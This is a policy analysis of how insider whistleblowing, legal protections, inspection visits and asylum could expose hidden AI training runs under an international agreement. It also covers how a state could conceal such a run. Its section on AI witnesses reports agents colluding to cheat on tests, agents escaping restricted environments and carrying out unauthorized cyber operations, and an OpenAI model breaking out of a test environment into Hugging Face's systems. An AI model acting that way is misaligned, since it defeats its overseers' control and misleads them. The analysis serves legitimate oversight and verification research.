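Some developers have published lists of the people who worked on their models. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, listed about 200 for its V3 model. All four models date from 2023 and 2024. The first three companies classed 85, 222 and 712 of these people, respectively, as "core" contributors. Each company decides who counts as a contributor, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks only a few hundred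 of them are critical to progress.

The lists leave out many people who might notice a forbidden run. OpenAI's list, for example, omits the Microsoft staff who designed and managed its computers. Builders and maintenance technicians would know a data center's location and rough size, and the electricity company would know how much power it draws. Chip dealers and shipping agents might remember an odd buyer. Finance staff would have to disguise the bill, which for 10,000 H100s comes to more than $300 million at 2025 prices. Officials would have to approve the project.

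Most of these people would know too little to report a violation. An engineer who runs the training can multiply chips by days and see that the total is over the limit, but she may not know whether her employer has declared the run. The officials know both, but the state has probably chosen them for their loyalty. An agreement could cheaply increase the number of people who know enough to report a violation by teaching technical staff the rules, which Soviet biologists never learned, and letting them check their employer's declarations.

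Hiding a training run adds to the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues note that a state wanting to put a data center under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one. Tampering with chips to defeat monitoring would also involve more people. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told them that changing an existing chip's design normally takes several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail, so many people at the factory would hear of it.

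### A formula for leaks

Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of revealing it each year. The chance that at least one of them does so is then

P = 1 − e^(−pnT)

where p is the leak rate (the chance per person per year), n is the number of people who know, T is the number of years, and e is about 2.718. The product pnT is the expected number of leaks. When it is small, P is almost equal to it, so halving the group roughly halves the chance.

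Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to test conspiracy theories. He estimated a realistic leak rate from three American secrets that employees or contractors had exposed: PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the FBI laboratory's unreliable forensic evidence; and the Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the leak rate from that. He got about 4 per million for PRISM and Tuskegee and 245 per million for the FBI.

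He then applied the lowest rate to popular conspiracy theories. If the moon landings had been a hoax and all 411,000 people whom NASA employed at its peak had known, the secret would have had a 95 percent chance of coming out within 3.7 years.

The Soviet germ program gives another estimate of the leak rate. Biopreparat began in 1973 and Pasechnik defected in 1989, so it had one senior defector in about 16 years. With Davis's figure of 50,000 staff, the rate is 1/(50,000 × 16), or 1.25 per million staff per year. By the earlier estimate, only about 360 of them officially knew what the work was for, and counting only those gives 174 per million. Both rates are probably a little low, because the program had 50,000 staff only at its height.

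The table applies each rate to a hidden training run that involves 500 people and takes two years from planning to the finished model.

| Secret | People counted | Years | Leak rate per million | Chance of a leak, 500 people, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, all staff | 50,000 | 16 | 1.25 | 0.1% |
| PRISM, all NSA staff | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.4% |
| Tuskegee, all Public Health Service officers | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.4% |
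| Biopreparat, cleared staff | 360 | 16 | 174 | 16% |
| FBI laboratory, all staff | 500 | 6 | 245 | 22% |

An even chance of a leak would require a rate of 693 per million, about 550 times the rate for all Biopreparat staff but only four times the rate for those with clearance.

The results differ so much mainly because the rates count different people. The low rates divide the leaks by an entire payroll, and the high ones by a group closer to those who knew. Either kind works if it is applied to the same kind of group it was calculated from. If a state hides the purpose of a run from nearly all of its 500 staff, as Biopreparat did with its employees, the chance of a leak is a fraction of one percent. If all 500 know that they are breaking an agreement, it may be 16 percent or more. The chance of a leak therefore depends more on whether the state can hide the purpose from its engineers than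 on how many it has. Hiding it is probably harder for a training run than for a germ weapons program, because a fermenter can also make vaccine, but an engineer can see the size of the run she is working on.

These rates are rough. The Soviet rate is based on only one defection, so the true rate could easily be five times higher or forty times lower. Iraq offers a partial check. Its nuclear program employed about 27,000 people, but no insider is known to have revealed its main method of enriching uranium during the ten years before the Gulf War. The PRISM rate predicts 1.1 leaks, with about a one in three chance of none, and the rate for cleared Soviet staff predicts 47. Most of the Iraqi workforce must have known too little to leak anything useful, or been much more afraid than the Soviet scientists.

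### Where the formula misleads

Grimes's method has attracted a lot of criticism. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that it relies on three secrets that all came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. Grimes accepted that this was possible, but thought he had more than made up for it by using very large headcounts, such as the whole staff of the NSA for PRISM. Hagen replies that an institution's size indicates very little about how many of its people could discover a particular secret.

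His other main objection is that one leak is often not enough. Mark Klein, a telephone technician, said in 2006 that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. The Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals. A group of Black professionals, one of whom worked for the Public Health Service, sent an editorial denouncing the study to two leading newspapers and got no reply.

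Grimes's rates therefore measure how often somebody leaks and is believed. An inspectorate could act on weaker evidence than a newspaper, since it needs only a good enough lead to look further. If it followed up every credible tip, reports like Klein's would count, and the effective leak rate would rise.

Hagen also notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed, a problem that is worse for AI than for most secrets. A leak three months after a forbidden model is finished might let other governments punish the state that built it, but it would not undo the training.

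Grimes's original formula also had an error that sometimes made the cumulative chance of exposure fall over the years as the people who knew a secret died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction* and kept his conclusions, which had assumed groups of constant size. In Bauch and mjrobbins' *Reader Comments* (2016), a critic asked whether a method is any good if a major error in it makes no difference to the result. The error doesn't affect the table, because the number of people there stays the same.

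A bigger weakness is the assumption that leaks are independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later article by Grimes, states that each leak is a separate event, unaffected by earlier ones. The historical leaks look less independent. Alibek and the second defector from Pasechnik's institute both came forward in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The engineer who explained Iraq's magnetic separators fled within months of a lost war. People seem to talk when a government is weak, and a stable government may go many years without a leak.

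Uneven loyalty across projects also lowers the odds of a leak, even if average loyalty stays the same. At the rate for cleared Soviet staff, a project with 2,000 people who know the secret has an even chance of leaking within two years. If nobody ever talks in half of such projects and people talk twice as often in the other half, the average leak rate is unchanged. But the chance of a leak falls to 37.5 percent, because many of the extra leaks come from projects that would have leaked anyway.

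AI staff may be more willing to talk than weapons scientists were, because many of them fear the technology they work on. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Someone who believes that has a reason besides politics or money to report a forbidden run. But an engineer who fears powerful AI may fear a rival country's version even more. A government hiding a training run would surely tell its staff that the other side was cheating, as the Soviet army told its germ scientists. It could also avoid hiring people who worry about AI.

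### Keeping the group small

A state that understands the formula will try to reduce n. Baker and colleagues expect a violator to use a small, well-vetted group and keep it under surveillance, perhaps partly to protect the technology from theft. The state could also divide the work so that each team sees only its own part. One team might prepare data and another write the software for linking chips, and both could plausibly believe they were working on a permitted model.

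But recruiting even a small team means approaching more people than will join, and everyone who turns down a job knows the project exists. Scher suggests that inspectors or police could increase the state's risk of exposure by running sting operations, in which fake recruiters offer researchers work on a covert project. Researchers who suspected a trap might then report a genuine offer to protect themselves. Scher also expects that making the research a crime would reduce the total effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it would depend on whether people believed the law would be enforced. A government running its own project could promise not to prosecute.

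The pool of suitable recruits is also small. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would slow to about a third of its current speed. If that is right, inspectors could focus on finding out what those 500 people were doing. Rotblat had much the same idea when he proposed a register of scientists.

Small experiments make secrecy easier. Scher reports on a study of the algorithmic improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, eight H100s can do that much work in under four days. A few researchers with one server could run experiments of this size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world. Using the same study, MIRI estimates that its proposed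 chip limits would block only about a third of such improvements.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of people needed for the training run. If a team can train the same model with a tenth of the computation, it needs 30,000 chips instead of 300,000, so it has fewer suppliers to deceive and fewer technicians to hire.

Covert researchers would still have to test their ideas at a larger scale, where they would be most exposed. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites evidence that the benefits of several of the most important advances change with scale. MIRI proposes that inspectors review the code for every training run above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips and look for techniques that aren't on an approved list. Under this rule, a secret team could not use a registered data center for its large tests without revealing what it had discovered, so it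 would need a hidden data center and people to build and run it.

### When AI does the research

Insider reporting has always depended on governments needing many people to build a weapon, and AI may remove that need. According to Scher and colleagues, some large technology companies were already saying in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI developers. Writing code is only part of research, though. When MIRI answered critics of its draft treaty, it still thought AI systems were not good enough to drive progress, but warned that this could change. Scher wrote in 2026 that the leading companies were working to automate their engineers and researchers. Humans were still important to the work, but he expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. By the time an agreement took effect, AI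 systems might be doing much or even all of the research.

At the rate for cleared Soviet staff, the formula puts the chance of a leak over two years at 16 percent if 500 people know, and at 1.7 percent if automation cuts that number to 50. If AI also shortens the work to one year, the chance falls to 0.9 percent. Even if each of the remaining people were ten times as likely to talk, the chance in that one year would be only about 8 percent.

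Scher concludes that a secret project will need both experts and chips until AI can do the research, and only chips after that. AI systems are also easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. Their one advantage for inspectors is that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. MIRI considers automation one of the main reasons to reach an agreement soon.

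Baker and colleagues mention people who would remain, such as leaders, overseers, and the workers who build and maintain data centers. The leaders would be the hardest to recruit as informants, and the builders might not know what the data center was for. Such a project would have lost most of the middle layer found at today's AI companies, the people who understand the work but didn't order it. Pasechnik and Chang came from that layer. As it shrank, an agreement that relied on insiders would increasingly depend on construction workers, technicians and chip suppliers noticing something odd.

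### Could AI systems report violations?

If AI systems replace human researchers, perhaps they could replace human whistleblowers too. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agreement might require developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove this training, but whoever removed it could also become a whistleblower.

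Some AI models have already reported wrongdoing in tests, without any treaty requiring it. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which researchers showed the model evidence of serious misconduct and instructed it to take initiative. It sometimes tried to contact the authorities. Willison's *t3dotgg/SnitchBench* describes a test that the developer Theo Browne then built to try the same thing on other companies' models. The test gives a model evidence of fraud and a tool for sending email. When asked which models will report the fraud, Willison answered that "they pretty much all will", according to Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*. Dubach adds that much of the public outrage over Claude came from people who had misunderstood how particular the conditions were. The results show that models can recognize wrongdoing and act on it when the instructions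 encourage them to, but they are little evidence of what a model would do if its owner had told it to keep quiet.

*Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) describes two hotlines that opened in September 2026 to take such reports from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The hotlines followed incidents in which agents had colluded to cheat on tests, escaped from restricted computing environments and carried out unauthorized cyber operations that people failed to notice for weeks. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, built one of the hotlines for agents with very limited internet access. These agents can often only request web pages, so they write their reports into the address of the page they request. The other hotline also accepts reports from people, and lets both people and agents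 choose whether to make a report public.

Agents may use such channels without much encouragement. Сизов also reports an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents mathematics problems. After one agent found a loophole, cheating spread through the group, and the agents "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents turned against the cheaters, eventually outnumbering them 24 to 14. They checked the fake proofs, warned other agents and complained to the organizers. Some that couldn't get support reported the cheating through a tool meant for reporting software faults.

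An AI agent working on a hidden training run would be an unusually good witness in some ways. It might have seen the code, the logs and the number of chips, which inspectors can test. It also has no relatives whom a government could threaten. But it knows only what its operators show it, and they could tell it the run is permitted. If a thousand copies of one model made the same accusation, they would be closer to one witness than to a thousand, because they share the same training and may make the same mistake. A rival state could also prompt a model to write false reports in bulk. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026) raises a related worry about how agents policing each other would affect cooperation.

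The biggest obstacle to using an AI model as a witness is that the accused government would control it. The government could choose a model that doesn't report, retrain one that does, or disconnect the data center from the internet, which it would probably do anyway to keep out foreign hackers. Retraining a model not to report would take a few engineers at most, so there might be only two or three of the extra human witnesses that Baker and colleagues hope for. If they revealed secrets at the same rate as cleared Soviet staff, three people would have a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the secret for two years.

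Reporting by AI could work better in registered data centers, where inspectors might check which model is running. It could expose a company that was cheating without its government's knowledge, since the government would have no reason to help silence the model. Inspectors could also bring their own AI auditors. Baker and colleagues discuss auditors that would examine a developer's code and records and then have their memory wiped, so that they couldn't carry secrets away. Inspectors would choose and control such an auditor, so it would not depend on the loyalty of anyone in the project, but it could examine only computers the inspectors already knew about.

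## Protection and safe channels for people who report

An engineer who wants to report a hidden training run needs a law that protects her and a way to send the report unnoticed. Existing laws give her some help if her employer is cheating without the government's knowledge, but almost none if the government runs the project or has classified it.

### The law in December 2026

The table compares the rules that come closest to protecting an AI insider. The American bill has not become law.

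| Rule | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks at the largest developers | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | A court order and legal fees |
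| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the European Commission's AI Office; the public as a last resort | Compensation and temporary court orders |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill | Employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | Violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security | The employer or the federal government | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
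| China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI | Users of a service | Breaches of the rules | Government departments | None |

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its whistleblower protections cover employees with safety roles, so a technician who keeps the cluster running would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that this threshold is too high. They prefer the Senate bill's "substantial and specific danger", a standard that has protected federal employees for decades. They also argue that many of the worst risks from AI are still legal, so a law that protects only reports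 of lawbreaking would not protect people who report those risks. For example, in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and warned the government.

This matters less for a hidden training run. If a state wrote an agreed limit into its own law, exceeding it would be a crime or a regulatory offense, and ordinary whistleblower laws would usually cover reports of violations.

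Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, according to MeriTalk. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill's referral to a committee as its latest action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. In July sponsors drew the FRONTIER Act from that draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Congress could also weaken what California has done.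 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

The European rules are the broadest. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that wants to sell a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission. Hiding such a model is therefore a breach that an employee, a contractor or a chip supplier could report. The AI Office has run an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. An employer that punishes someone who reported has to prove that it acted for another reason, and people cannot sign away these rights in a contract.

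China's rules let users complain about an AI service but don't mention employees or retaliation. A Chinese engineer who reported a breach to her own authorities would depend on their goodwill.

### The disputes at OpenAI

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

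One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. He kept the shares because OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which an engineer on a secret project could not count on. Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's alleged use of illegally restrictive agreements, according to Grassley's office.

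A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to justify it with clear and convincing evidence. But concerns about a product's effect on children would probably fall outside the law's definition of catastrophe, in which case the company would not have to meet that standard.

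The second dispute was about contact with outsiders. In late September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so it has no legal force. Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

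ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on a promise between companies to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) adds that Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders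 can't tell who is right.

Whoever is right, the law would have given the researchers little protection on this point, because METR is a private organization and neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists private evaluators among those to whom an employee may report. Employees who talk to an international inspectorate could end up in the same dispute over whether a conversation was a leak or part of the job, so an agreement would have to specify in advance who may share what information, and with whom.

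### When the government runs the project

These laws all depend on the government wanting to know. SB 53 directs reports to state and federal officials, and the Senate bill directs them to the employer or to federal officials. If those officials are hiding the run, reporting to them only reveals who has doubts. The European rules have the same limit, since the AI Act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive leaves national laws on classified information in force.

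The United States has special rules for staff who handle classified information. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. A 2012 presidential directive and later laws forbid retaliation against those who use these channels. All the permitted recipients are American officials. Giving classified information to a foreign government is a crime, punishable in the most serious espionage cases by life imprisonment or death. The staff of an international inspectorate would also have no authority to receive American secrets.

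The government's rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal violations of law. Classifying a training run to hide that it broke a treaty might well violate those rules. But an employee who told an inspector about the run on that basis would be relying on a court to agree with her later. She can challenge the classification internally, but that would again alert the people hiding the run.

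Even the permitted channels are not very safe. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee who tried to expose the agency's surveillance before Snowden did, had first cooperated with an inspector general's inquiry. The government later charged him under the Espionage Act, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty only to a minor offense. In August 2026 a watchdog found that the NSA's secrecy agreements did not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency did not teach its staff their rights (Wagner 2026, *Watchdog*). The Trump administration was then considering using such agreements much more widely across the government. In response, Virginia Democrats proposed a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if they are disciplined for violating the agreements (Wagner 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

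Other countries are stricter. In Britain, a member of the security services who discloses official information without permission cannot defend himself by arguing that the public needed to know. Its highest court confirmed this in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer. In China, anyone who supplies state secrets to a foreign organization ordinarily faces five to ten years in prison. The sentence can be life in serious cases and death in the most serious.

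Governments can tell their own staff to speak up. Scher cites a 1973 order by CIA director James Schlesinger that all employees report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. He suggests that leaders who join an AI agreement could announce that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense even if a superior ordered it. A leader hiding a project could make the same announcement, but this would give his own staff a reason to report him.

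### What a treaty would have to add

Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection rules would protect an informant from his own government. Any protection would have to come from his country's own laws.

An AI agreement would therefore have to oblige each state to change its own law. The treaty text would not be enough, because in many countries a court applies the national secrecy statute until the legislature amends it. The United States passed such a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. For an AI agreement, the new laws would have to do four things:

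1. **Legalize the report.** Secrecy laws would need an exception for telling the inspectorate about a suspected violation.
2. **Grant immunity.** The exception should cover related charges too, since a prosecutor who can't charge the report itself may charge the reporter with copying a file or opening a database. It should also cover honest mistakes. The EU directive already protects anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, and it excuses how they obtained it unless that was a crime in itself.
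3. **Cancel confidentiality agreements** to the extent that they forbid such reports.
4. **Limit what people may disclose.** Otherwise no state would agree, because the exception would also cover anyone who wanted to hand a rival its best model.

States should pass these laws before the limit takes effect. Otherwise, engineers would still face the old penalties for reporting during the months when, as Melman's teams concluded, hiding things is easiest.

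Article X of MIRI's draft treaty is the fullest attempt to write such rules. It protects employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information, along with their family members and close associates. To qualify, the person reporting must act in good faith and give credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, such as concealed chips, an undeclared data center or a false declaration.

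The draft treaty forbids dismissal, blacklisting, harassment, lawsuits, prosecution, imprisonment, travel bans and visa cancellations as retaliation. Any contract that limits a protected report is void. The treaty's technical body, which would oversee inspections, keeps confidential channels that people can use anonymously, and each state connects its own channels to them. States also offer asylum. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity violates the treaty, and the Executive Council could respond by demanding extra monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending the use of force.

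The draft protects people who report to the technical body or to any state in the agreement, so an American engineer could legally give her information directly to the Chinese government. Governments would be far more likely to accept protection that covers only reports to the technical body.

The draft also has weaknesses that could endanger the people it means to protect. It requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The body may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but even without her name, a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project would reach Beijing, and its details might identify her. Exempting reports from individuals from the sharing requirement would fix this.

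A report also may not lead to an inspection. The draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and during that time officials from other states may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The report would still reach the other government's intelligence service, which could investigate further on its own.

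The draft forbids prosecution only when it is retaliation. A government could claim it was prosecuting an engineer for revealing secrets, as it would anyone else. An explicit exception in secrecy law would leave less room for that argument.

### A building the state cannot watch

Legal protection after the fact is little use to someone whose government stops the message or arrests her first. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary tools for secure communication, including anonymity networks such as Tor, do not help people who work under cameras or on computers that their employer has tampered with. Their paper for RAND proposes regular visits in person, which would work as follows:

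1. The verifying body sets up and guards a building near the developer's offices.
2. The developer periodically sends all its relevant employees there. Because everyone goes, a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informant.
3. Each visit lasts the same time, so nobody attracts attention by staying to talk.
4. The verifying body checks that the visitors are who the developer says they are. It can look at their publications and social media, ask questions that someone in the job should be able to answer, and judge whether the number of people is normal for the work.
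5. Each employee reads the developer's declarations about her own work on a supervised computer. The files might include training code and a record of how the developer divided its computing among projects. A representative of each side watches her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The verifying body can't read the files. It can only take a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, to confirm that the developer declared the same thing elsewhere.
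6. An inspector asks a narrow set of questions that both sides have agreed on. The employee can say that a declaration doesn't match what she has seen, or briefly describe a violation and where to look.

The fifth step matters most for a hidden run inside a registered data center. An engineer would notice if a job that used 20,000 chips for two months appeared in the records as 5,000 chips for two weeks.

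The workload is manageable for a single developer. If 500 employees each came once a quarter, the building would receive 2,000 visits a year, or about eight each working day. Visits should be at least that frequent, because a large training run may take only three months. The scheme would not work for whole supply chains, since TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues would invite only the most relevant people from such companies. The rest would use anonymous internet channels, which should be safe enough for staff who aren't closely watched.

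The specialists who could defeat the monitoring hardware are few enough that all of them could be invited to report. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, and that the few groups that are very good at attacking hardware know each other. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips might need to recruit from this group.

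The limits on what inspectors may ask employees protect the developer's secrets, but they could also help it intimidate its staff. Baker and colleagues expect employees to tell the developer if inspectors press them for trade secrets. An employer who may ask what the inspectors wanted to know can also ask what the employee told them. It would be safer for employees to complain about such questions to a joint panel.

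Visitors should also have to leave phones and recorders outside. If an employee could record her visit, her government could demand the recording as proof that she had kept quiet. The rule would protect her the way a secret ballot protects voters, who can't prove how they voted, so nobody can check whether a threat worked.

### Loyal staff, impostors and missing names

A state that plans to cheat will know the rules of the scheme, and it has several ways around them.

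It could send everyone and rely on their loyalty. Then the scheme would work only if a safe room made people more likely to talk. If the visits made each person four times as likely to speak as cleared Soviet staff were, the chance of a leak over two years would rise from 16 to 50 percent when 500 people know the secret, and from about 2 to 7 percent when 50 do. Nobody has tried the scheme, so the factor of four is an illustration. Some increase is reasonable to expect, because Soviet scientists had no comparable channel.

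The state could replace the people who know with impostors, but this is risky because each impostor would learn about the deception and could reveal it when alone with an inspector. Random checks would also help. If 50 of 500 visitors are impostors and inspectors thoroughly investigate 30 visitors chosen at random, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 is an impostor. An actor could memorize a job description, but without a phone or computer would struggle to answer a real engineer's technical questions for an hour.

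The easiest way to cheat is to leave people off the list. If a state moved 50 engineers to a secret site and declared only the other 500, every visitor would be genuine and could honestly report that all was well, so checking visitors would not reveal the other 50. Inspectors would have to notice who was missing, and Rotblat's register of scientists was meant partly for that. People usually know who has left their team, so an inspector could ask every visitor which colleagues had recently moved to other work, which they could answer without revealing technical secrets.

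Baker and colleagues are unsure how well such a scheme would work. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, though neither group has trial results to support its view.

### Interviews by inspectors

The visits resemble the interviews that inspectors already conduct, but their purpose is to give a willing person a chance to talk. Interviews can also expose people who mean to lie, because a group that lies has to keep its story consistent under questioning.

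Existing rules give the interviewee little privacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a facility's staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state present, who may object to questions they consider irrelevant. Under MIRI's draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do work that the treaty now restricts, and a researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Scher suggests the same safeguard. It would protect a researcher from foreign recruiters, but it would also stop her from saying anything her government didn't want to hear. One solution would be to let the home state watch through a window, so it could see that nobody was mistreating her but could not hear her answers.

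States can also block inspectors' access to the person who knows most. For years Iran refused to let the IAEA interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist Western governments regarded as the head of its past weapons work.

The inspections in Iraq show the limits of private interviews when witnesses are not safe. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis privately. On 7 March 2003, Hans Blix told the Council that his inspectors had requested private interviews with 38 people and that ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Others had wanted an official present or a tape recording, to show that they had said nothing disloyal. By then the government had apparently told people not to ask for either. Blix still doubted that anyone inside Iraq could speak free of pressure.

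Routine visits would avoid part of this problem. In Iraq the inspectors picked out 38 people by name, so each of them knew that the government would want to know what he had said. If 500 people visited every quarter, the government would have no particular reason to question any one of them. Scher also suggests two other ways to give staff chances to speak. Inspectors could work full time inside high-risk companies, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also be required to submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research was under way. An employee who knew of such research would then have to either sign a false statement or explain why she wouldn't sign.

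## Asylum and getting families out

Laws against retaliation are little use when the state that enforces them is hiding the training run. That state can hold an engineer's passport or question her parents, and other governments may not learn of it for months. Other governments can offer her asylum, a promise to let her stay and not to send her home.

Asylum protects an insider only after she has left, and it does not protect relatives and colleagues who remain. Her departure also ends her access to the project and alerts her government, as Pasechnik's did in 1989. Inspectors would learn only what she knew when she left, and they would have to use it before the state cleared the site.

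### Does a whistleblower count as a refugee?

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside her own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A state that has joined the convention may not send a refugee back to that danger. An engineer who is still in her own country does not meet the definition, however great the danger.

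Once abroad, she would have to show that her government wanted to punish her for one of those five reasons. Her government would reply that it was prosecuting an ordinary crime, since every state punishes people who reveal its secrets. The UN refugee agency's handbook for officials who decide these claims distinguishes persecution from punishment for a common crime. Under the handbook, an excessive penalty can amount to persecution. That would help an engineer facing a possible death sentence more than one facing two years in prison.

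Courts have been fairly receptive to people who exposed corruption. In 2000 an American appeals court ruled in a Philippine customs officer's case that exposing corrupt officials can express a political opinion. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled similarly that year for a Ukrainian businessman who had filed a corruption complaint. In 2011 the American immigration appeals board required applicants to show that their opposition to corruption was a central reason for the harm they feared. But the people in these cases had exposed officials who were enriching themselves, often against their government's stated policy, while an engineer who reported a state's hidden training run would be exposing the policy itself.

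Her best argument may come from the handbook's guidance on soldiers. Punishment for desertion can count as persecution if the soldier refused to join military action that the international community condemns. A training run that broke a treaty might count as similar conduct. But courts have applied the idea cautiously. André Shepherd, an American soldier who deserted in Germany to avoid returning to Iraq, applied for asylum there in 2008. The German authorities refused, and a Munich court rejected his appeal after the EU's highest court set a strict test.

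Scher and colleagues suggest that governments may need to amend or supplement the convention so that reporting an AI violation clearly qualifies. A supplement would be quicker, because only the members of the AI agreement would have to accept it.

### Special routes for people with secrets

Besides refugee law, the United States has several special routes for admitting foreigners whose knowledge it wants. The Senate approved another in 2003.

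| Route | Who qualifies | Limit | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 intelligence clause | People whose admission serves national security or the intelligence mission | 100 people a year | Immediate family, who count toward the limit |
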